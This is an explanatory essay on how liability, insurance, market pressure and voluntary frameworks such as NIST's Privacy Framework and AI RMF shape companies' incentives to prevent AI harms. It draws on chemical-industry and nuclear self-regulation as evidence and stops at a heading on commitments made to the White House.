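Some companies can pay far more than others. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about people who are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay in full what a court awards. A person with $30,000 has the same financial reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one. Trout used $20 billion as a test for AI companies because that is about the most that insurers will cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could clearly have paid that much. Trout was less sure about the startups, including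 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, although Anthropic's revenue was growing fast.

The company with only $1 billion to lose is therefore a poor model of the richest developers, but a better one of the many smaller firms that build products for hospitals, employers or power companies. A rich company can also put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay. Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout. A severe pandemic started with the help of AI could cost more than that.

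The biggest weakness of liability for harms to society is probably that companies can escape lawsuits. Shavell pointed out that victims may not sue when a harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, and gave health and environmental risks as examples. Many AI harms are similar. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of people losing trust in what they read online, for which it may be difficult to hold any one company responsible. They add that future generations can't penalise today's companies, and they expect AI companies to invest too little in preventing such harms. The grid company would find it harder to escape a lawsuit, because everyone notices a blackout and investigators could trace its cause.

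Because companies sometimes escape lawsuits, the law can try to compensate by raising damages. If an injurer has to pay in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore the right incentive, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). But at that rate a court would have to award $40 billion for a $10 billion blackout, so the remedy works only on companies rich enough to pay several times the harm. It also does nothing about harms for which nobody ever sues.

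Administrative costs count against both lawsuits and regulation. Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly puts the victims' share of the money awarded at roughly half. But these costs arise only after somebody has been harmed, whereas a regulator may have to inspect a thousand harmless products to find a dangerous one. This is a good reason not to regulate every AI product in the same way.

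Whether liability or regulation works better depends heavily on the kind of harm. If a solvent company's AI system injures an identifiable person, liability may largely be enough to control the risk. If the harm is enormous, or spread thinly over millions of people, the case for regulation is stronger. Shavell thought societies already followed roughly this division, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious health and environmental hazards directly.

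The liability rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a court would treat the backup as reasonable care. The grid company would then escape liability by buying it, and would break even with $2 billion at stake, because 1% of $2 billion is $20 million. Under strict liability, it would need $4 billion at stake to break even. Companies could therefore have more reason to follow a voluntary framework if courts used it to judge reasonable care, or if lawmakers created a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it followed a named framework.

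Negligence law also leaves gaps. A court can ask whether a developer ran a well-known safety test, but it will struggle to say whether the developer should have invented a better one. Ball notes that liability proposals for advanced AI focus on customers who misuse a system and hurt somebody else. Judges and juries would have to decide how much a developer should have done to prevent a customer's crime. Ball questions whether such lawsuits should play a predominant role, or any role, in governing how companies develop the most advanced AI.

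Shavell concluded that liability and regulation generally work best together. A regulator can set a moderate minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to go further. If companies are too poor to pay damages or too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the minimum. In his model, however, a company must meet the minimum before it may operate, whereas a voluntary framework sets no such condition.

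### Insurance

Insurance could in principle solve the problem of companies that can't pay. Full cover for the grid company would cost about $100 million a year, since the insurer would face a 1% chance of paying out $10 billion. With the backup installed, the fair price would fall to $50 million. The company would save $50 million by spending $20 million, so it would have the same incentive to install the backup as if it had $10 billion of its own to lose.

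A company with $1 billion has little reason to buy that policy. Without insurance, it would lose an average of $10 million a year, and nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. So the law would probably have to require the insurance. Trout cites research on environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies took too little care when they could not pay for the harm, and a study of drilling companies in which compulsory insurance helped.

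The insurer must also be able to observe how careful the company is. It can check whether a backup exists, but it may find it much harder to check whether engineers test a new model carefully or take warnings from junior staff seriously. If the premium stays the same however careful the company is, Shavell's analysis implies that full cover could make the company less careful than it would be with its own $1 billion at risk.

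Insurers have sometimes reduced risk very effectively. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund a research institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout also acknowledges cases where insurers charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to complete checklists rather than reduce risk.

Existing policies probably cover most of the small losses that AI systems cause now. But they almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so the grid company's insurer would pay nothing after a blackout. Trout concludes that insurers could do much to reduce catastrophic AI risks if the government made a few major developers buy cover, ideally from a specialised insurer they owned jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has an obvious interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research. But even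 Trout thinks insurance needs a legal mandate to reach the largest risks.

### Customers and reputation

Customers can give a company a reason to make its product safer, even without the law. If they know that the product is dangerous, they will pay less for it. A power company that buys grid software would itself be harmed by a blackout, so it might insist on the backup before signing a contract.

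Market pressure works best when customers can see the danger and are the ones who would suffer from it. Trout finds that it is much better at preventing accidents that hurt customers than accidents that hurt outsiders. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give the example of software that courts buy to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime before trial. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who are not the customers.

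Reputation could fill some of the gap, since a company that harms outsiders may still lose business. Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to remind organisations of this, but some evidence from pollution suggests that such reminders would not be enough. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a significant amount of stock market value, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Investors seem to have subtracted very little beyond the expected fines and clean-up costs.

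Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They again found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data. A likely explanation is that the people who breathe a factory's smoke are usually not the people who buy its goods.

These studies do not prove that reputation is useless for AI. They report averages, and a company that blacked out half a country would attract far more attention than a typical polluter. A developer whose customers can easily switch to a competitor may also have more to fear than a chemical plant. But even a ruined reputation can't cost a company more than it is worth, so fear of bad publicity won't make the grid company with $1 billion to lose act as if it had another $3 billion at stake.

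### Careful companies and careless rivals

Competition can stop a company from buying a safeguard it would otherwise buy. Suppose a richer grid company would bear half of the $10 billion loss. The backup is worth $25 million a year to this company and costs $20 million, so the company buys it. Then a rival enters the market without a backup and charges less. If the first company expects that having the backup will lose it $10 million a year in profit to this rival, the total cost of the backup rises to $30 million a year, and the company no longer buys it.

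The rival earns most of that $10 million in profit instead, so society loses little or none of it. For society, the backup still costs $20 million and prevents $50 million in losses. If a rule required every company to have a backup, no company could win customers by going without one, and the careful company would again be willing to buy it. Some companies may therefore want a law that forces them to do something they would not do alone. A voluntary framework can't assure them that their rivals will do the same, because the rivals that compete by cutting costs are the most likely to ignore it.

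Trout thinks competition is a serious problem among developers of the most advanced AI, because their race for market share distorts how they spend their research money. Companies also have less reason to fund safety research because competitors can use the results. If a $20 million project would save each of five companies $10 million, it is worth $50 million in total, but none of the five has a reason to pay for it alone.

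Competition can encourage safety. Trout reviews economic models in which companies with otherwise similar products compete on safety, sometimes spending too much on it. But this depends on buyers caring about safety and being able to judge it. Buyers have little reason to pay more to prevent accidents that hurt only outsiders, and if nobody can check safety claims, careless companies can easily make them too.

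### Conscience and the fear of harsher laws

The first step of the argument may seem too cynical. The people who run a company have consciences, and many would buy the backup simply because they did not want to cause a blackout. Their employees can also put pressure on them, since few industries depend so much on people who could easily find another job. Trout notes that many AI workers live in California, where a contract can't stop them from leaving for a competitor, and that employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a very credible threat to leave when its board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

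That episode is good evidence that employees of AI companies have power, but they used it to keep their boss. To use it for safety, employees must know about the danger and agree that it is serious. They may also own shares in the company and so profit from a faster release. If the most worried people resign, the remaining staff may be less cautious on average. Leaders who care about outsiders can close the gap if their company can afford it, but the framework can't ensure that such people are in charge.

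Self-interest might still make companies careful if they expect a disaster to bring harsher laws. Trout compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and warns that it would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. But each company counts only its own share of the harm to the industry. Suppose a blackout led to laws that cost the industry $5 billion, of which the grid company would pay a fifth. Avoiding that share would add $5 million a year to the backup's value to the company. If the company already bore a tenth of the blackout's cost, it would now value the backup at $10 million, which is still half its price.

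An industry association that could make its members share the cost of the backup would have more reason to buy it than a single company would, because without it the laws would cost the companies together an average of $25 million more a year. But the association would need a way to deal with members who refused to pay. The threat of legislation also has to be believable. If lawmakers take a company's adoption of a voluntary framework as a sign that no law is needed, the company may avoid harsher rules by announcing that it uses the framework, without buying the backup.

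## Whether a privacy framework is a good model for AI risk

Before it wrote the AI RMF, NIST published the Privacy Framework in January 2020 (NIST, 2020), which tried to interest companies in harm to other people by pointing out how that harm could hurt the companies too. Louis Au Yeung thought this framework was too lenient for AI. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the Privacy Framework works and how well voluntary protection has served people's privacy in the United States.

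### From a person's problem to a company's cost

NIST defines privacy risk as the likelihood that data processing will cause problems for individuals, together with the impact if it does (Lefkovitz, 2020). Data processing means everything an organisation does with data, from collecting it to deleting it.

This covers much more than theft. One of NIST's examples is the smart electricity meter, which records a household's power use in such detail that it can show what people are doing at home. Some communities felt watched even though the meters worked as their makers intended. The possible problems NIST describes range from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, lost money and physical harm.

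NIST then connects these problems to the organisation. They directly affect individuals, groups or society, and as a result the organisation may have to pay for breaking the law, lose customers, or damage its reputation and internal culture. Executives already manage consequences like these through enterprise risk management, so NIST hopes the connection will lead them to treat privacy on a par with other risks and give it a fair share of the budget. This will probably help a privacy officer who has to convince a finance director.

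The rest of the framework is a long list of desirable outcomes. An organisation picks the ones it considers most important, compares them with its current practice and works on those it has not yet achieved. It does not have to achieve every outcome on the list.

### A running app and its users' routes

NIST's *Resources* page also lists four worksheets for assessing privacy risk and a catalogue of problems. Suppose a company uses the worksheets for an app that records where people run. Hackers might steal the routes. The company also sells location data to a broker, as its privacy notice allows. One user has moved to escape a violent former partner, and most of her runs start and end at her new home, so the data could reveal where she lives.

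On the first worksheet, the company describes what the app is for, which laws apply and what it has promised its users. On the second, it maps what happens to the data at each stage and adds context, such as how sensitive the data is and whether users can see what the company does with it. On the third, it matches each use of the data with the problems that use could cause. NIST's catalogue includes physical harm, so a careful analyst would note that somebody could use the routes to find and attack a user.

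The company then scores the risks. NIST's *Using Risk Management to Improve Privacy in Information Systems* (2015), a set of slides on a draft of the method, gives the formula:

privacy risk = likelihood of a problematic data action × impact

The likelihood concerns the users: how likely is it that this use of the data will create a problem for them? But the slides define impact as the adverse effects on the organisation. The worksheet divides these into several kinds of cost, which the company scores out of ten and adds up. Here are some invented scores for the app:

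| | Theft by hackers | Sale to a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a problem for users | 3 | 6 |
| Legal costs | 7 | 1 |
| Direct business costs | 6 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 | 3 |
| Damage to internal culture | 3 | 1 |
| Total impact | 24 | 6 |
| Risk (likelihood × total impact) | 72 | 36 |

The harm to a person becomes a business cost in the rows between the two likelihoods and the totals. The sale is twice as likely as the theft to cause a problem, yet it gets half the score, even though the runner's former partner could turn up at her door in either case. Every US state requires companies to tell people about certain data thefts, and thefts make headlines, while a sale that complies with the privacy notice may never be noticed.

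On the fourth worksheet, the company chooses its safeguards. It could delete the first and last 300 metres of every route, which would help the runner in both cases. Or it could encrypt its database, which would address the risk at the top of the list but not change the sale.

NIST's guidance lets a company consider the potential impact on individuals when it decides how to respond to a risk, and recommends looking for problems even where the company complies with the law. The company could therefore stop the sale because of what it wrote on the third worksheet. It could also choose a more convenient response. In its draft of the framework's next version, NIST (2025) lists privacy notices and consent mechanisms as ways of "sharing risk with individuals". The runner who taps "I agree" would then take on part of a risk that she can't assess.

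Harm to individuals does sometimes become a cost to the company, as NIST describes. In October 2026, General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 36 attorneys general over how it had collected and shared drivers' data, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. But the conduct dated from 2024 and earlier, and the settlement came more than two years after Texas first took public action. Legislators and public lawyers also created this cost. Zweifel-Keegan argues that state privacy laws strengthen this kind of enforcement, so the same conduct would score lower on a company's worksheet in a place without them.

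### What version 1.1 adds about AI

NIST released the draft of version 1.1 in April 2025 and expected to finish it that year (NIST, 2025), but published the final version on 8 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). In a blog post at the start of 2026, the agency also promised examples of how to carry out the framework and a guide for small businesses (NIST, 2026).

Much of the revision rearranges the list of outcomes to match NIST's newer Cybersecurity Framework. IAPP (2025), a professional association for people who work in privacy, called the draft "minor but significant". The draft's main addition is a short section on AI. It explains that developers may train a system on data they collected without consent, and that the system may then reveal people's personal attributes by guessing them. Attackers may also extract information from the system. In a membership inference attack, they work out whether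 a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal that the person was a patient if the records came from a clinic. People can also use generative AI to make invasive images of others, and biased systems can make important decisions about people.

*NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the final text covers machine learning, large language models and automated decisions. A team that builds or uses a model can assign responsibility for privacy, review its policies as the system changes, and decide how much personal data the model needs. These steps are sensible, but they don't change NIST's basic reasoning.

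In the draft, NIST acknowledged that AI risks go beyond privacy and referred readers to the AI RMF. It also warned that measures can conflict. For example, a developer might protect people's privacy by training a model on artificial records instead of real ones, but the artificial records may be skewed and make the model less fair.

### Are the harms of AI really different?

Barrett and colleagues quoted a single sentence from Au Yeung about why AI needs more than the Privacy Framework. With the missing steps filled in, the argument might go like this:

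1. Linking harm to business costs persuades a company only when the harm comes back to the company.
2. AI systems can injure people who have no connection with the company.
3. Money cannot make up for some of these injuries.
4. A framework for AI therefore needs stricter elements than the Privacy Framework has.

The word "only" makes the first step too strong. The worksheet might alert the managers of the running app to a danger they hadn't thought of, that their data could lead a violent man to his victim, and they might be horrified. But if they have money for one project this year, the number the worksheet gives them for choosing it measures the damage to the company. For harms that stay outside the company, the worksheet therefore has the same weakness as self-interest in general.

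The second step is true, but it is also true of privacy. In 1999, a New Hampshire man obsessed with a young woman named Amy Boyer bought her work address from Docusearch, an online information broker. He went there and killed her. Boyer had never been a Docusearch customer, and she could not have stopped the sale because she didn't know about it. The state's supreme court later ruled that a broker can owe a duty of care to the person whose information it sells.

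Docusearch's information, however, was deadly because a murderer used it, whereas a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian without anyone intending harm. A failure in software that runs a power grid could also injure thousands of people in one night, which a data leak is unlikely to do. These differences are probably the best reason to treat some AI systems more strictly than most data processing. They apply to AI that controls dangerous equipment, and much less to a program that sorts job applications.

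The third step has a similar problem. No payment could bring Boyer back, and no court can undo the publication of a secret. It is also unclear how much follows from a harm being irreparable. Cars kill people every year, but most countries allow them, with rules about brakes and driving licences. If a harm is irreparable, there is a good reason to prevent it rather than pay for it afterwards. But whether the law must force a company to prevent it depends on whether the company would do enough by itself, which was the question in the first step.

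Au Yeung's other reason for treating AI more strictly than privacy was that AI can violate fundamental values. Privacy is one of those values, so this is an odd reason, whatever one thinks about weighing rights against benefits. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects privacy, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has separate articles on private life and personal data. NIST cites the Universal Declaration and describes privacy as a safeguard for autonomy and dignity.

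The objection weakens the contrast between AI and privacy more than the conclusion. If threats to fundamental values call for stricter elements, then the Privacy Framework should have had them too, and NIST started the AI RMF from a model that was already too weak. The EU took roughly this view of privacy. Its data protection law is compulsory, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

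However, a supporter of the Privacy Framework can argue that privacy is as fundamental as any other value and that a voluntary approach protects it well enough, so a voluntary approach should also be enough for AI. To choose between these two arguments, one has to look at what voluntary privacy protection has achieved.

### Notice, choice and broken promises

The American record goes back to the 1990s, long before NIST's framework. It mostly concerns simpler tools, so it is only indirect evidence about the framework.

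For most online business, the US government relied on "notice and choice". A company published a notice about what it did with people's data, and anyone who disliked it could go elsewhere or sometimes opt out. Congress passed laws for particular areas, such as children's data, and left much of the rest to industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, surveyed a random sample of commercial websites for *Privacy Online*, its 2000 report to Congress. It found that 88% disclosed something about their privacy practices, compared with 14% two years earlier.

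That was fast progress for a voluntary approach. But the FTC also looked for four basic practices: telling people what the site did with their data, giving them a choice, letting them see their own data, and keeping it secure. Only 20% of the sites that collected personal information followed all four even in part. The threat of legislation had evidently got companies to write something down, but it was much less effective at changing what they did. A divided Commission asked Congress for a law, and Congress did not pass one.

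Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited would spend about 200 hours a year doing so. If hardly anyone can read these policies, customers' ability to go elsewhere puts little pressure on a company.

Industry groups also tried to regulate their members. Online advertising companies set up the Network Advertising Initiative around 2000, when a law seemed possible. According to the World Privacy Forum, a research group, the initiative had shrunk to two member companies a few years later. The dot-com crash explains some of this, but the threat of a law had also faded. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, promised to check its clients every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000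 of these checks, and TRUSTe settled.

The FTC's role is the most interesting for AI because it turned voluntary promises into something like obligations. US law forbids deceptive business practices, so the FTC can act against a company that breaks a privacy promise. A company that promises nothing about privacy may have little to fear from this rule. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, a host of personal websites that had allegedly shared users' information after saying it would not.

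When a company deceived people about privacy, the FTC usually reached a settlement in which the company agreed to improve its practices for the next 20 years. The FTC generally couldn't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking the settlement afterwards. Facebook settled over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

When the FTC enforces companies' promises, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. If the running app's notice says "we may share your location with our partners", the sale to the broker doesn't break the promise. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when no promise was broken. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this power against companies with poor security and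 against sellers of location data.

### What goes on inside companies

Laws and privacy notices reveal little about what employees actually do, and researchers who went to find out came back with very different accounts.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed chief privacy officers at large American companies for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They chose people whom others in the field regarded as leaders and let them describe their work at length. US privacy law looked weak and full of gaps on paper, but these officers did more than it required. Many thought notices and consent forms gave them little guidance, and instead asked what customers would expect and what might harm those customers. The officers had access to top executives and worked with the people who designed products.

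The officers often mentioned the government when they explained why. The FTC's idea of unfairness was vague and kept developing, so a company that followed the existing rules couldn't be sure it was safe. New state laws also forced companies to announce data breaches, which embarrassed them and got the attention of senior managers. The study is therefore good evidence that companies can go beyond the letter of the law when a regulator is watching, but it doesn't show what these companies would have done without one.

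For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor and sociologist Ari Waldman interviewed less senior people who worked on technology products, including engineers and lawyers. The book *Industry Unbound* (2021) added several years of fieldwork, including observation inside companies and evidence from internal documents. Many of the engineers had little contact with the privacy staff. Some thought privacy meant only keeping hackers out, and others saw it as a form to complete near the end of a project. The ambitious programmes that privacy officers described often did not reach the people writing the software.

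Waldman calls the result symbolic compliance. A company appoints a privacy officer, writes policies, trains its staff and fills in assessments. These steps make it look as if the company is obeying the law, even if its product still collects as much data as before. Regulators and judges may then accept the paperwork as proof of compliance, partly because paperwork is easier to check than a product. Waldman took the idea from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that courts treated companies' anti-discrimination policies and grievance offices as signs of fair treatment without closely examining whether they worked.

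The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leaders, who were likely to run better programmes than most and had good reason to describe them favourably. Waldman's interviewees were closer to the product but might not have known about decisions senior staff made before a project reached them. A privacy officer can sincerely believe that the company considers privacy from the start while an engineer there has never heard of the policy. None of these researchers measured how many people were harmed, so the interviews can't show which companies protected their users best.

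Waldman's findings are the more worrying for a voluntary framework. NIST's worksheets could do a lot of good if the engineer who built the running app's data feed read the third one and changed the code, but they would do very little if a consultant completed them after the launch and filed them. In both cases the company would have a full set of worksheets to show anyone who asked.

### What industry and campaigners told NIST

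The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, thought NIST should build on its existing work. Writing to the agency in September 2021, it called NIST's process for developing the Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks "undeniably successful" and wanted the same process used for AI (ITI, 2021).

ITI's case for flexibility was reasonable. The same kind of neural network can help a drone avoid collisions or help track a particular group of people, so a rule about the algorithm would not address how it is used. ITI preferred a focus on outcomes, such as whether a model discriminates, and warned that detailed technical requirements would slow adoption and hold back innovation. It also noted that many harms from AI were still unknown, which makes it hard to write rules against them in advance.

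But by success, ITI mainly meant an open process, which gets companies to accept the result. It offered no evidence that either framework had reduced harm. The Privacy Framework does have users. The IAPP reports that it appears throughout the association's certification for privacy managers, and that Tennessee gives companies a legal defence if their privacy programme reasonably conforms to it. These are signs of influence, but the example of Waldman's engineers shows that an influential document may not change a product.

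ITI also conceded a difference that weakens the comparison. When NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework, it could refer companies to standards and practices that experts had developed over decades, but many of the equivalents for AI did not exist yet. A company that is free to choose how it reaches an outcome still needs a known method that works. ITI sensibly concluded that NIST should update the AI framework regularly, but early users would have fewer established methods to draw on than their colleagues in cybersecurity had.

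The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, was dissatisfied with voluntary privacy protection. In its *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021), EPIC told NIST that companies would have "minimal incentive" to spend money on the framework without oversight and possible penalties. It suggested fines, compulsory impact assessments before a system goes into use, outside audits, and disgorgement, which means making a company give up the revenue, data or technology it gained by breaking the rules. It also wanted NIST to ban systems that claim to read people's emotions from their faces.

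NIST had no power to do most of this. When EPIC commented on the second draft a year later, it still wanted penalties, but it also asked for something NIST could provide: guidance to help regulators design their own enforcement. EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) supported the impact assessments NIST had recommended in the draft. It objected that companies would carry out these assessments internally, with no outside review, and could "falsely claim adherence without repercussion".

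The last part goes slightly too far, because a false claim to follow the AI RMF could be a deceptive practice, and the FTC has pursued those since its GeoCities case. But it is hard to prove such a claim false. The running-app company can choose its own outcomes from the Privacy Framework, rank the theft of its users' locations as a greater risk than their sale, keep selling them, and still truthfully say that it uses a NIST framework. The FTC would have a much easier case if the company had promised never to sell the locations.

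## What companies have done under voluntary commitments

A company can truthfully say that it uses a voluntary framework without changing much. To find out whether voluntary programmes affect what companies do, researchers usually compare companies that joined with companies that didn't. This comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join.

Suppose that, without a voluntary programme, a careful chemical company would cut its pollution by 10% a year and a careless one by 2%. If only careful companies join a programme that has no effect, members' yearly cuts will be eight percentage points larger than non-members'. But careless companies may be keener to join, since they have more to hide. If only they join, and the programme doubles their yearly cut to 4%, members' cuts will be six points smaller than non-members', even though the programme worked.

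The chemical industry is a useful first example because US law has required its factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they have joined a voluntary program.

### A promise from the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered for it too, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

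The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a mandatory programme for members with ten principles and six codes covering over 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified practices but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target, and could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for falling short.

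Responsible Care was much like the AI RMF, under which an organisation also sets its own limits and nobody checks. It put more pressure on its members, however, because they had to report to one another.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. A pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, an ordinary solvent. Then they estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and calculated:

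relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive result meant that a factory was dirtier than its peers. The researchers averaged each firm's results, giving more weight to larger factories, and looked at how the average changed from year to year.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large and well-known firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

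That could mean the programme made members complacent, or only that members differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. King and Lenox used a second method that controls for any lasting differences between firms. Members still seemed to do slightly worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those, since membership in the sample grew from 130 firms to 160. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that Responsible Care did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

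The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A member could honestly have reported great progress, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme deserved little credit for it. After 1990, non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' and regulators' attention to the firms outside it.

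### Cleaner or safer?

Economists later tried to account better for which firms join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked to a firm's other factories for something that would make the firm more likely to join but would not otherwise affect the factory they were studying. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a factory in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also make its Louisiana factory a member. The pressure in New Jersey should not change the Louisiana factory's emissions in any other way. If members like the Louisiana factory don't become cleaner than similar factories outside the programme, the programme probably isn't working.

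The method assumes that Dow's engineers in Louisiana learn nothing useful from the clean-up in New Jersey. That may not be true, although the two researchers ran statistical checks on it. In this early version of their work, Responsible Care members did not reduce pollution relative to similar non-members, and in several comparisons they polluted 7–9% more. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 factories between 1988 and 2001 and put the increase at 15.9%. The size of the effect depends on the details of the analysis, but neither version supports the claim that Responsible Care made the average member cleaner.

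But the same two researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 factories, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller figure of 0.66 accidents per 100 factories, though even that reduction would save $180 million a year across the industry.

A programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, injures its own workers and gets into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If this explains Responsible Care's results, the programme helped companies do something they already had strong reasons to do, and failed where the harm fell on other people. A voluntary AI framework could then be quite good at preventing failures that embarrass the company, but much less good at preventing a slow loss of trust in elections.

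King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Responsible Care took a step toward this in 2005, when it began to require third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 factories before and after the change and found no discernible effect on the average member's emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). So outside checks alone are not enough. If a company may choose its own target, an auditor can confirm that it has a target and a plan without making either more ambitious.

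The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that third parties audit nearly 1,200 factories and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell how much of that cut would have happened without the programme.

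King has since become somewhat more hopeful. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he says his research with Lenox helped reform Responsible Care. He finds that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

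### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of self-regulation that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every US company that runs a nuclear power station has belonged to it since.

INPO sends in people who know how to run a reactor. Around 2010, a team of about 20 visited each site every two years and spent two weeks watching the staff at work. Many of the inspectors came from other power companies, so they could recognise bad practice, and they took good ideas home. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out everyone's grades. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot.

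A bad grade also makes insurance more expensive. Nuclear power companies insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which uses INPO's assessments to charge well-graded sites less. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a company that lost its INPO membership would have trouble getting insurance at all. INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

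INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut down a power station. The most famous case of the two working together was at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported problems from 1984, including staff sleeping on the job. INPO kept pressing because it was dissatisfied with the company's response, and the NRC eventually closed the plant. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs. This gave other companies good reason to take INPO's letters seriously.

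The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, INPO reported, typical output was above 91% and most power stations had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation exposure fell by a factor of seven.

It is hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing. Every company joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO also did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. INPO blamed weaknesses in the station's safety culture and told other operators to study the case.

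*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that AI companies' associations could play a similar part. That seems reasonable, provided that AI companies also copy the parts of INPO that are unpleasant for its members.

At present, most companies face little outside pressure to follow voluntary AI frameworks. A company that uses the AI RMF does not have to let a competitor's engineers inspect it or explain a poor rating to its rivals, and its insurer does not receive inspection results. In many fields, no regulator is prepared to shut it down if it ignores advice.

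Nuclear operators also had more to gain from safety. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A safer power station therefore often earns more money, unlike a social media platform that recommends fewer false stories.

Even INPO is having trouble recruiting new companies. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit, partly because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Most of these companies have not built a reactor yet, so they may still join. The chair of the NRC has justified plans for fewer government inspections by pointing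 to the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO works partly because companies fear the NRC, its success could become a reason to weaken the oversight it depends on.

### What sixteen companies promised the White House

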